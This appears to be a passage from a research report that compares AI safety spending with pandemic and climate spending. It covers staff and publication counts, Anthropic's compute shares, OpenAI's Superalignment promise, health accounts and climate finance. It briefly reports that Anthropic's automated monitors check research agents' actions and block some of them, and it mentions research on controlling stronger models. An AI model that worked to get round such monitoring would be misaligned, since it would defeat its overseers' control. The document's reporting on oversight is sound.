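Projecting an old trend forward can underestimate current funding. McAleese calculated that funding had grown by about $13 million a year on average. Adding two years of that growth to his 2024 total gives about $137 million for 2026, less than a seventh of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit.

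## Estimating what AI companies spend

Grant records leave out most of the safety work that AI companies do themselves, because companies pay their own researchers from revenue or investors' money. The leading AI developers declined to say how many people they had working on safety when a columnist asked, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Outsiders have instead tried to estimate spending from staff numbers, publications and shares of computing.

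### Counting staff

Stephen McAleese's survey, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, puts AI companies' safety spending at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He estimated how many people worked on each company's safety team, multiplied that by typical pay and doubled the result to cover the other costs of employing them. By this method, a team of 20 people who each earn $200,000 costs $8 million a year.

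The estimate dates from around 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. It equals 29 percent of the grants McAleese counted for 2024, so it made company spending look like a modest addition to charitable funding. Even when the estimate was made, its weak point was doubling salaries to cover other costs. That is a sensible allowance for desks, benefits and managers, but the computing for a safety researcher's experiments may cost far more than her salary.

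In March 2026, at the columnist's request, the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai looked for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people working full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4 percent. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It used broad criteria, including people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. It also covered security and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health, so its count is closer to a middle or wide one than a narrow one. But the search could easily miss people whose public profiles don't mention safety.

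OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low. Anthropic said that its safety work was "not siloed into one function" and that the count of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. The objection to the method is fair, because 1,000 engineers who each spent one day a week on safety would do as much work as 200 full-time staff, and a search for safety staff might find none of them. But the companies gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much to add. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be less than 7 percent of the workforce.

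Estimating the cost of 373 people requires an assumption about pay. If they earn $300,000 each and the total is doubled, as in McAleese's estimate, they would cost about $224 million a year, seven times his figure. At $500,000 each, they would cost $373 million with the same doubling. Part of the increase over his figure is probably real growth, and part comes from Glass.ai's generous definition. Both totals leave out most of the computing costs.

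A headcount also gives a poor idea of what a team can do. According to the column, a core team of roughly a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize, and one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that guides Claude, Anthropic's AI model. These examples are equally good evidence that important work can be cheap and that, as the columnist suggests, technology companies put little money behind their grand claims.

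### Counting publications

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 378 company publications, made up of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index of publications. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but DeepMind's index starts in 2023.

Finke gave a language model only the titles, and it estimated the probability that each one was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to one or zero. A title with a 45 percent chance of being about safety, 35 percent for capabilities and 20 percent for something else would therefore count as not about safety, even though safety was the most likely category. Finally, he fitted a curve for each company to estimate how safety's share of its publications had changed over time.

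The share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dated from 2023. But he allowed that its safety research might not have shrunk, and that the teams behind products such as its coding tool might simply have become more vocal. The margins of error overlapped or nearly did, which is a reason not to rank the companies on this evidence.

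Readers found larger problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program hadn't searched. If Anthropic moved more posts there over time, its measured safety share would fall even if its researchers published as much safety work as before. Finke agreed that he needed to make a second version.

That error is easy to correct, but another reader argued that no collection of public documents could answer the question. Finke had expected companies to publish successful capability results after about six months. The reader replied that companies rarely publish research that would make their most advanced models more capable, though many publish safety work that is also commercially useful. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects and ten of the others. Safety would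 make up 44 percent of its publications but 10 percent of its research.

DeepMind has the opposite problem because it publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models. This research lowers safety's share of its publications but gives no information about how the company divides its work on those models.

Another commenter dismissed the exercise, claiming that none of these companies does safety work that could prevent human extinction. On that view, a narrow count would be zero for all three.

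Finke thought the biggest flaw in his count was that it treated all publications equally, and he suggested weighting them by number of authors. That would bring the count closer to staff time, but a two-person experiment that used thousands of chips would still count for less than an essay by five people.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate their computing. It included a first set of results from inside Anthropic.

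Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety work in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what counted as safety.

Anthropic's count follows the main-purpose rule. When computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and therefore called its figures conservative. Soni's report doesn't give the amount of such computing. If it were 10 percent of research computing, counting half of it as safety would raise safety's share from 6 to 11 percent.

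News outlets disagreed about what a second figure, 12 percent, measured. Soni, Infobae and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of research computing used for AI-driven research on any subject. Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of computing goes to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

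Soni's version is the most likely. Two other accounts match it, and it would explain Bloomberg's range, with 6 percent applying to all research and 12 percent to the AI-driven part. EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks later.

If Soni is right, safety took 12 percent of the computing used for AI-driven research and 6 percent of all AI research computing. The AI-driven part then can't have been much more than half of the total, even if none of the remaining computing went to safety. If it was a quarter, safety received 4 percent of the rest. Anthropic's agents would then have used a larger share of their computing for safety than its other research did, perhaps because safety research involves many small experiments that are easy to delegate. The dispute doesn't affect the 6 percent, which every account except Bloomberg's gives as safety's share of all AI research computing.

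One week is a small sample. A company might start a huge training run the next week, which would lower safety's share even if the safety teams' work didn't change. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if AI companies coordinate to slow development.

Safety's share of a company's computing can also differ from its share of the company's effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, includes Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less computing than training the most advanced models, so the percentage doesn't measure the company's whole commitment to safety. For example, a company could have 20 percent of its researchers working on safety but use only 6 percent of its computing for that work.

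The 6 percent may also leave out the computing Anthropic uses for monitoring, which Infobae's examples of safety work don't mention. Mint reports that automated monitors check every action of Anthropic's research agents before it happens. In August they reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 to people. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored.

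### OpenAI's 20 percent

A company's promise of computing power is weaker evidence of spending than its records. In 2023, OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the promise and that executives turned down the team's requests for computing power.

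According to Fortune's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. The sources said other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but a source said the shortage of computing power had stopped its more ambitious projects. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. After resigning, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

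Even a company that kept such a promise might spend less than it seems. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by then, spread over four years. That amount is fixed, while AI companies' computing grows fast. If a company's computing doubled every year, a fifth of its original amount would be 2.5 percent of what it had three years later. Taking 20 percent of OpenAI's 2026 budget would therefore greatly overestimate what it promised, let alone what it delivered.

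OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments for safety reasons on 7 August 2026. Within a week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to OpenAI data reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The chips assigned to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

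These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing in OpenAI's analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Counting all of Astra's lost computing as safety spending would therefore overstate the unused computing almost sevenfold. The precaution still had a cost, since OpenAI presumably had reasons to prefer using those chips for Astra. That cost is the difference in value between Astra and the work that replaced it, and there is no public estimate of it.

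### From 6 percent to dollars

Anthropic's share is more useful alongside its accounts, which became public in October 2026 when it filed for a stock market listing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025.

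That money pays for running Claude for customers as well as for research, and the 6 percent applies only to research. The calculation therefore needs an assumed research share:

safety computing = total computing cost × research share × 0.06

There is no good public figure for the research share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, gives an example of a company that uses 68 percent of its computing for research (64 percent for capabilities and 4 percent for other research) and 19 percent for serving customers. The example is only an illustration, and Anthropic may well differ, since it had $16.3 billion of revenue in six months and has many customers to serve. The table uses 68 percent as a high case, with 50 and 25 percent as alternatives.

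| Assumed research share | Research computing, first half of 2026 | Safety computing at 6 percent | The same rate for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $2.24 billion | $134 million | $269 million |
| 50 percent | $4.48 billion | $269 million | $537 million |
| 68 percent | $6.09 billion | $365 million | $730 million |

With a research share of 50 percent, one company's safety computing would cost about $537 million a year, 17 times McAleese's estimate for all the companies he counted. That would be about 29 percent of the 2026 total of $1.85 billion on Manifund's list of funders, with a range of 15 to 39 percent across the three cases. It would look almost equal to the list's 2025 total of $566 million, but only because the figures come from different years.

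The same assumptions give $70 million for the first half of 2025, or $140 million over a year, about a quarter of that year's grants. Nobody has published Anthropic's safety share for 2025, so this is mostly a check on the arithmetic. It suggests that grants and company spending on computing may have grown at similar rates. If so, leaving companies out would distort the level of AI safety spending more than its growth.

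The annual figures could easily be too high or too low. The sample week in July fell just after the six months that the accounts cover, and the grants are mostly commitments and plans, while the computing is a cost that Anthropic has already recorded. Doubling the first-half figures probably understates the 2026 total, because Anthropic's computing has been growing so quickly. Its computing bill averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the filing on a single set of contracts, with SpaceX's AI business, that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. However, safety's share could fall if most of the new chips go to customers or to training larger models.

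With the same assumptions about pay as before, the 119 people Glass.ai found at Anthropic would earn $36 million a year. Doubling that, as McAleese does, gives a cost of $71 million. Adding $537 million of computing brings the total to about $608 million, or 17 times their pay. If Anthropic's true safety staff were twice as large, the total would still be more than nine times their pay. McAleese's method, which only doubles pay, would leave out most of the spending.

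### What the prospectus leaves out

Anthropic's S-1, the form a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, could have settled some of these questions, but the figures journalists took from it mostly concern revenue, losses, computing and contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi, lists ten main takeaways, including the company's cash, growth and computing commitments. None of them gives a safety budget.

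He also thinks that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" because it wants to sound like a normal company. Meta had reason to make its safety spending look large, but a company selling shares has reason to make it look small, since investors may see safety spending as money that earns no profit. The same company might therefore define safety spending broadly in one document and narrowly in another without stating anything false.

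The filing also includes a $200 million commitment, mentioned by Hindustan Times, to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and societies. A narrow count would leave it out, but a middle count could include it as research into a serious harm. Without a stated period, the commitment can't be converted into a yearly amount.

The other figure is the total value of Anthropic's computing agreements, up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally that The Indian Express cites. If half of that went to research, and the 6 percent safety share applied to that half, safety would receive about $2.4 billion a year, more than Manifund's total for all funders in 2026. But some of the agreements are conditional, the eventual bill could be lower, and nobody knows what share safety will receive in 2030.

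### Checking the companies' figures

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to its internal data, and monitor measurements like the 6 percent. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that every leading AI company regularly report how it uses its computing and have independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the company uses the computing they can see in the way it claims and has no hidden computing.

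These proposals aim to slow AI development, and definitions suited to that purpose would distort a count of safety spending. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests classifying doubtful work as capability work, because a company trying to evade a limit would relabel its research. This reasoning is sound for a limit, where letting capability work through is the worse mistake, but the same rule would understate safety spending.

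Not everything outside the capability category counts as safety, either. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing. Most of the freed computing goes to serving customers, which rises from 19 to 51 percent. Other research, the category that includes safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computing as negligible. Even a good audit of chips would barely count the work of a philosopher who spends a year on what an AI system should value, or of a lawyer drafting a company's safety rules. Companies would also have to publish their safety payroll before anyone could add up what they spend on safety.

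## Pandemic spending, counted narrowly and widely

Pandemic spending is easier to look up than AI safety spending, because governments publish their health budgets while AI companies keep most of their safety spending private. It is not much easier to count, though, because few governments have a budget line for it. The money is budgeted together with routine vaccination, hospital care and defence against chemical and nuclear weapons. Published estimates of global pandemic spending range from about $10 billion to $267 billion a year.

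### The treaty budget and work on engineered pandemics

The smallest figure in common use is Ord's $1.4 million a year for the Biological Weapons Convention. The money pays for a unit that helps countries carry out the treaty. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the treaty talks, notes that people often call the Convention weak, partly because it has no formal system for checking that countries obey it. The budget is small partly because governments never set up such a system, which would be expensive.

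Ord's figure of $1.4 million leaves out voluntary contributions. The UN disarmament office's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation* describes extra support for work in Africa. One grant, the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), is worth 4.5 million Canadian dollars over about three years, or roughly US$1 million a year. Adding that grant alone would raise Ord's figure by more than half.

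Philanthropy aimed at the worst pandemics belongs in the same layer, but its totals are incomplete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended less than $3 million for biological risks in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants probably total much more.

### What the United States spends on biodefence

A Johns Hopkins series on US federal health security funding gives the most useful breakdown, because it separates programmes that deal only with biological threats from programmes with several purposes. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) covers natural epidemics, accidental releases, terrorism and major disasters under health security. The table divides the president's budget proposal for fiscal year 2017 into categories, starting with the one closest to a narrow count.

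| Category | Proposed for 2017 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $1.64 billion | $1.64 billion |
| Pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases | $1.33 billion | $2.97 billion |
| Programmes for several hazards and general preparedness | $7.10 billion | $10.07 billion |
| Radiological and nuclear security | $2.45 billion | $12.52 billion |
| Chemical security | $0.42 billion | $12.94 billion |

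The official total is $12.95 billion, almost eight times the biosecurity line; the small difference is due to rounding. Most of the gap between the biosecurity line and the total comes from programmes that cover several hazards, which make up 55 percent of the money. A hospital emergency plan paid for by one of these programmes would help in a pandemic, an earthquake or a bombing. If 30 percent of the money for these programmes counted as pandemic spending, the pandemic total would be about $5.1 billion, but the published categories don't show whether 30 percent is too high or too low.

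Even the $1.64 billion includes too much for a narrow count. American biodefence grew rapidly after the anthrax letters of 2001, but anthrax almost never spreads from person to person. An anthrax attack could kill many people in one city without threatening civilisation, so stockpiling drugs against it belongs in a middle count.

The largest total nevertheless appears in arguments about extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts its cost calculation from the almost $13 billion that the US government expected to spend on health security in 2017. More than a fifth of that money was for nuclear, radiological and chemical threats. The paper acknowledges that nobody had measured how much the spending reduced the chance of bioterrorism or a natural pandemic.

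More recent American figures cover medical countermeasures, meaning drugs, vaccines, tests and other products for use in an emergency. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Multiyear Budget* (2026), from ASPR, the federal agency that leads on health emergencies, adds up the cost of researching, buying and stockpiling them for civilians. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, federal health agencies want $53.5 billion for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 ($17.8 billion a year) and will have $20 billion ($6.7 billion a year) if funding stays flat. Only the lower figure is an estimate of spending, and both include products for chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks.

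### Preparedness across the world

The broadest count comes from the OECD, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, which estimated what countries spend on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics. *Closing the Deal* (2025) gives their estimates as $113 billion in 2016, $267 billion in 2021 and $230 billion in 2022. The report is by the G20 High Level Independent Panel, a group of health and finance experts who advise the G20 governments.

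Fan, Kim and colleagues, in *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, estimate that investment in preparedness is around $10 billion a year, less than a tenth of even the 2016 figure. Some of the gap arises because they divide the work into prevention, preparedness, response and recovery, and the $10 billion covers preparedness alone. The $10 billion may also be closer to a count of international money. *Follow the money* traced more than $165 billion of international financing for global health security between 2016 and 2022, 51 percent of which matched the categories that WHO uses to evaluate a country's preparedness. The matching share comes to about $12 billion a year.

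Individual programmes are small beside the world total. The United States gave $993 million to global health security work at two agencies in fiscal year 2025, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank and WHO helped set up, has awarded more than $1.2 billion over three rounds. DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile* repeats WHO's claim that these grants brought in another $11 billion. Adding that $11 billion to a total of government spending would probably count much of it twice, because it likely includes those governments' own money.

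The Pandemic Fund may receive much less than donors have pledged. In June 2025 it had pledges of $1 billion towards a two-year goal of $2 billion, and $667 million of the pledges depended on the United States. In *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025), the Independent Panel doubted that the fund would be viable without the American money.

Two estimates for the same year can also disagree. The G20 panel estimates that rich countries spent $122 per person in 2022, while the OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* gives $96. If both figures are averages over these countries' whole population of about 1.2 billion, the $26 difference amounts to more than $30 billion a year.

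The OECD's figure for the United States in 2023 is $279 per person, or about $93 billion in total. That is seven times the federal health security total for 2017, and six years of growth can't explain much of the difference. The OECD includes some immunisation programmes, disease surveillance and national laboratories, and its figures cover private as well as public spending. The federal series includes nuclear security, which the OECD has no reason to count. Neither total is wrong, but pandemic spending looks much larger or smaller depending on which one is used.

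Including general public health widens the count further. The Pandora Report (2025), a newsletter on biological threats, described a White House proposal to cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, from $9.3 billion to $4.3 billion. The cuts would include $1.4 billion for preventing chronic disease, which has almost nothing to do with pandemics. The full $9.3 billion therefore belongs only in a wide count, and even a wide count should arguably leave some of it out.

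### How health accounts file preparedness

Over 100 countries sort their health spending with the System of Health Accounts, a common framework that records who pays, who provides the care and what it is for. Preventive care is category HC.6. Of its six parts, the three most relevant to pandemics are immunisation (HC.6.2), surveillance and disease control (HC.6.5) and preparation for disasters and emergencies (HC.6.6). An outbreak investigator's salary would normally go under HC.6.5 and a pandemic exercise under HC.6.6. Treating infected patients is curative care, a separate category.

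The rules in the OECD's *Expenditure on Prevention Activities under SHA 2011* (2017) resemble the main-purpose rule. An activity counts as prevention if its primary purpose is to avoid disease or detect it early. When a budget mixes purposes that accountants can't separate, they assign the whole amount to the purpose with the largest share. If a $10 million laboratory budget spends $6 million on diagnosing patients and $4 million on surveillance, and accountants can't split the records, none of the budget counts as surveillance.

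Several costs that matter for a comparison with AI fall outside HC.6. Writing public health regulations counts as governance, and enforcing them outside health care goes on a separate list of related items. The accounts leave out what companies spend on complying, because the companies' main aim may be to stay in business or avoid a fine. The OECD acknowledges that these costs can be very large and suggests that a country could track them separately. A wide count of AI safety that includes compliance with the AI Act therefore has no counterpart in health accounts. A fair match would be a poultry farm's spending on keeping wild birds away from its flock, which the accounts exclude.

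In *Estimating country-level spending on pandemic preparedness* (2024), World Bank researchers Chawla and Schmunis tested how well health accounts could measure preparedness by comparing the accounts of Bangladesh, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam with separate reviews of each country's preparedness spending. Between 60 and 70 percent of the money under immunisation, surveillance and risk communication matched WHO's preparedness categories. The share was 10 to 12 percent for governance and administration, and less than 2 percent for everything else.

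Suppose a country spends $1 billion on health, with $60 million on immunisation, surveillance and public information, $50 million on administration and $890 million on the rest. The midpoints of those percentage ranges give about $39 million of preparedness spending from the first group and $5.5 million from the second. The rest could contribute anything from zero to $18 million, so the total would be roughly $44 million to $62 million. Most of the uncertainty would come from the last group, which has the smallest percentage but includes expensive hospital care.

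Chawla and Schmunis couldn't get more detailed data than this. The accounts include every vaccination, while WHO's evaluation covers whether a country has a delivery system that could respond to a new disease. Many countries also report spending on surveillance and public information as one sum. Animal health is a larger omission, since new human diseases often start in animals. Chawla and Schmunis found nothing like health accounts for that sector, and the best attempt to estimate its cost was a 2009 study of nine countries.

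A World Bank survey tool counts activities specific to health security, such as specialised laboratories, in full. For activities that only contribute to it, such as wildlife veterinary services, experts decide what portion to count. The result is probably more accurate than the accounts, but two groups of experts could choose different portions.

### Need is not spending

The often-cited figure of about $31 billion a year for pandemic funding is an estimate of need. In 2022 the World Bank and WHO calculated that low- and middle-income countries and their donors needed to spend $31.1 billion a year on preparedness, with $26.4 billion of it inside countries and $4.7 billion on international work. Some of that money was already being provided, and they estimated that at least $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding was required. REPPARE's *Closing the Deal* (2026), a critical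 assessment by a research group at the University of Leeds, treats the whole $31.1 billion as a funding gap, which is nearly three times the additional international funding.

The estimated need of $31 billion is less than the $230 billion the world already spends because it leaves out what rich countries need at home. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that the world spends several times what it needs to.

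The G20 panel has since proposed much larger minimums for preparedness spending, of 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP, or $110 billion to $220 billion a year, including $15 billion for regional and global needs. It also proposed that richer countries put 0.5 to 1 percent of their defence budgets, or $12 billion to $25 billion, into biosecurity and related work. Spending in 2022 was above the upper end of the GDP range, but the panel regards 2021 and 2022 as a peak. *Strategic prioritisation* (Chawla, Schmunis and Zindel, 2023) found that estimates of the new investment needed range from $15 billion to $50 billion, depending on definitions and methods.

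These numbers are all targets, so none of them belongs in a ratio with AI safety grants. The closest AI equivalent is Jones's calculation that spending 5 percent of GDP a year might be justified.

### The year makes a difference

Pandemic spending jumps after an outbreak and then gradually falls. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes how President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill after the 2001 attacks, with $1.1 billion of it for preparedness, surveillance and hospital capacity. The budget of the Hospital Preparedness Program, which prepares American hospitals for emergencies, then shrank consistently from 2003 to 2018, according to *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020).

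Covid caused a larger jump. Average spending per person in OECD countries peaked at nearly $140 in 2021 and was $101 in 2023. The OECD's growth rate of 6 percent a year since 2019 implies about $80 in 2019. The same countries, counted by the same rules, therefore spent about 75 percent more in 2021 than in 2019.

Immunisation's share of international preparedness funding also rose, from 15 percent in 2021 to 40 percent in 2022, as countries received Covid vaccines. Aid for pandemic work grew by 32 percent a year between 2020 and 2022, and Kalipso Chalkidou, WHO's director of health financing, has raised the possibility that it was crowding out aid for ordinary health systems. If so, part of the increase was money moved from clinics, which also help to detect outbreaks.

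The most complete grant totals for AI safety are for 2025 and 2026, when funding was rising quickly. The latest world total for pandemic spending is for 2022, when spending was still close to its peak. Foreign aid for health has fallen since then, and the OECD projected a drop of 14 to 29 percent for 2025 alone. If domestic budgets have also fallen, dividing a 2022 pandemic total by a 2026 AI safety total would overstate how much more the world now spends on pandemics.

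Emergency spending is the hardest part to assign to a year. Fan and colleagues estimate that $91.6 billion went to health support for Covid between 2020 and 2023, mostly for the response. This total must be incomplete, since the G20 panel's series rose by about $150 billion in 2021 alone. It averages $22.9 billion a year over the four years. But the OECD cites a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of a pandemic like Covid, and spreading the cost over the expected wait for one gives $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion a year. This longer average is more sensible for judging how much the world routinely spends on pandemics, though the four-year average describes 2021 better.

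The G20 panel estimates that Covid reduced output by $13.8 trillion through 2024, more than 50 times its estimate of what the world spent in 2021. Most of that loss was not spending on protection, though Jones's 4 percent figure includes part of it as spending to fight the disease.

### One dollar on both sides

AI could make pandemics more likely by helping someone design a pathogen, so some spending belongs to both risks. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme funds work on biological threats, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models, but the announcement of its first grants did not give a breakdown by area. The foundation also mentioned $25 billion "in the years ahead" for this programme and another on curing disease, without saying how it would divide the money or over how many years it would spend it.

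The biological grants arguably count as AI safety spending, since the foundation says it is making them because AI lowers the barrier to creating dangerous pathogens. But it plans to favour defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which would be just as useful against a natural influenza. In a separate update, the OpenAI Foundation says it aims to prepare for both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks.

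Suppose narrow counts find $50 million for AI and $100 million for pandemics, plus $30 million of grants that fit both. If the shared money goes to pandemics, the ratio of pandemic to AI spending is 2.6 to 1. If it goes to AI, the ratio is 1.25 to 1. Counting it on both sides gives 1.6 to 1, and splitting it evenly gives about 1.8 to 1. Wide totals are so much larger that $30 million would barely change the ratio between them.

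When AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the spending could count toward either AI safety or pandemic prevention. The same is true of some gifts in kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a programme in which OpenAI covers the cost of access for vetted developers working on diagnostics, vaccines and early warning. Two of the users screen orders for synthetic DNA. An analyst could value the gift at what customers would have paid or at what the computing costs OpenAI.

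### Which AI count each layer matches

The table sets each pandemic layer beside the closest AI count. The rows don't sum to a total because they cover different years and payers, and some overlap.

| Pandemic layer | Yearly figure | Basis | Closest AI count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | $1.4 million | Core budget, from Ord (2020) | Narrow |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, biological risks | $2.3 million to $2.9 million | Recommended grants, 2025 | Narrow |
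| US biosecurity programmes | $1.64 billion | Budget proposal, 2017 | Partly narrow, mostly middle |
| US pandemic influenza and emerging diseases | $1.33 billion | Budget proposal, 2017 | Middle |
| US global health security work abroad | $993 million | Funding for 2025 | Middle |
| World prevention, preparedness and response | $230 billion | Estimated spending, 2022 | Middle and wide together |
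| CDC | $9.3 billion | Budget before a proposed cut | Wide |
| Covid health support | $22.9 billion | Average, 2020 to 2023 | Wide |

AI safety spending has no real equivalent to Covid spending, because no AI disaster has yet required a worldwide emergency response. OpenAI's clean-up after the Hugging Face breach is the same kind of expense on a tiny scale. If pandemic spending is counted widely enough to include Covid, some of the gap between pandemic and AI safety spending therefore reflects damage that Covid has already done.

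Conversely, the pandemic totals have no category that matches AI companies' monitoring of their own models. The closest equivalent would be what high-containment laboratories spend to keep the pathogens they study from escaping. The G20 panel warns that the number of these laboratories is growing, but none of the totals above shows this spending separately. It may be included in research and building budgets, much as a safety researcher's computing is included in a company's spending on chips.

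## Climate spending, counted narrowly and widely

Climate change has by far the largest published spending total of the three risks. The Climate Policy Initiative (CPI), a research group that tracks money for cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, estimates that the world committed $2,008 billion in 2024. That is almost nine times the widest pandemic total, the $230 billion estimated for 2022. Climate accountants have argued for decades about what to count, so there is more evidence for climate than for AI or pandemics on how much that choice changes the total.

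### What the two trillion dollars pays for

The total comes from *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts about $2,060 billion for 2025. Almost all of the 2024 money, $1,907 billion, went to cutting emissions. Adaptation, such as flood defences, received $64 billion, and projects that do both received $36 billion. Energy received 48 percent of the total, transport 25 percent, and buildings and infrastructure 18 percent.

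Most of the money comes from private sources. Banks and other commercial financial institutions supplied $572 billion, households $333 billion and companies $327 billion. The household money includes $111 billion for battery-powered cars and $87 billion for small solar installations. An electric car's full price counts as climate finance even if a family buys it only because it is cheap to run.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts only the extra cost of an efficient vehicle, much like the extra-cost rule for mixed-purpose AI work. If an electric car costs $40,000 and a similar petrol car costs $34,000, CPI counts $40,000 and the IEA counts $6,000. The table compares the two organisations' figures for 2024. The last row before the totals combines several smaller items, and the columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

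| Item | CPI | IEA | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable power | $899 billion | $760 billion | CPI counts finance when investors commit it, the IEA when companies spend it |
| Transport | $492 billion | $312 billion | Full cost against extra cost; CPI also includes railways |
| Efficiency and other improvements in buildings and industry | $386 billion | $418 billion | The IEA includes some renewables here |
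| Electricity grids | $1 billion | $388 billion | CPI includes only lines that serve renewable power alone |
| Nuclear and other clean power | Not counted | $72 billion | CPI excludes nuclear investment |
| Adaptation | $64 billion | Not counted | The IEA tracks energy investment |
| Everything else | About $165 billion | About $80 billion | |
| Total without fossil fuels | $2,008 billion | $2,031 billion | |

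The totals are within about 1 percent of each other only by coincidence. The grid figures alone differ by $387 billion. CPI leaves out most grid investment because it is hard to tell whether a power line helps connect wind and solar farms or replaces an old cable. Abraham and colleagues estimate that adding new and replacement grids, metro systems and household spending on adaptation would raise CPI's total to about $2,250 billion.

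CPI has also revised its estimates for past years because its methods changed, raising its 2019 figure from $900 billion to $1,000 billion. That revision changed the climate total by only about 11%, but it is more than 50 times the $1.85 billion that funders are expected to give to AI safety in 2026, according to Manifund's list.

CPI leaves out resales of existing assets, because they pay for nothing new, and guarantees, because the guarantor may never have to pay. Estimates of needed investment are also separate from spending. Abraham and colleagues estimate that cutting emissions requires an average investment of $7,800 billion a year from 2025 to 2030. That figure is a target, like the $31 billion that the World Bank and WHO calculated for pandemic preparedness.

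### Investments that pay for themselves

An investor who puts $100 million into a solar farm expects to get it back, with a profit, from selling electricity, while a foundation that gives $100 million to researchers gets no money back. Adding the two together treats the investment and the grant as equal sacrifices.

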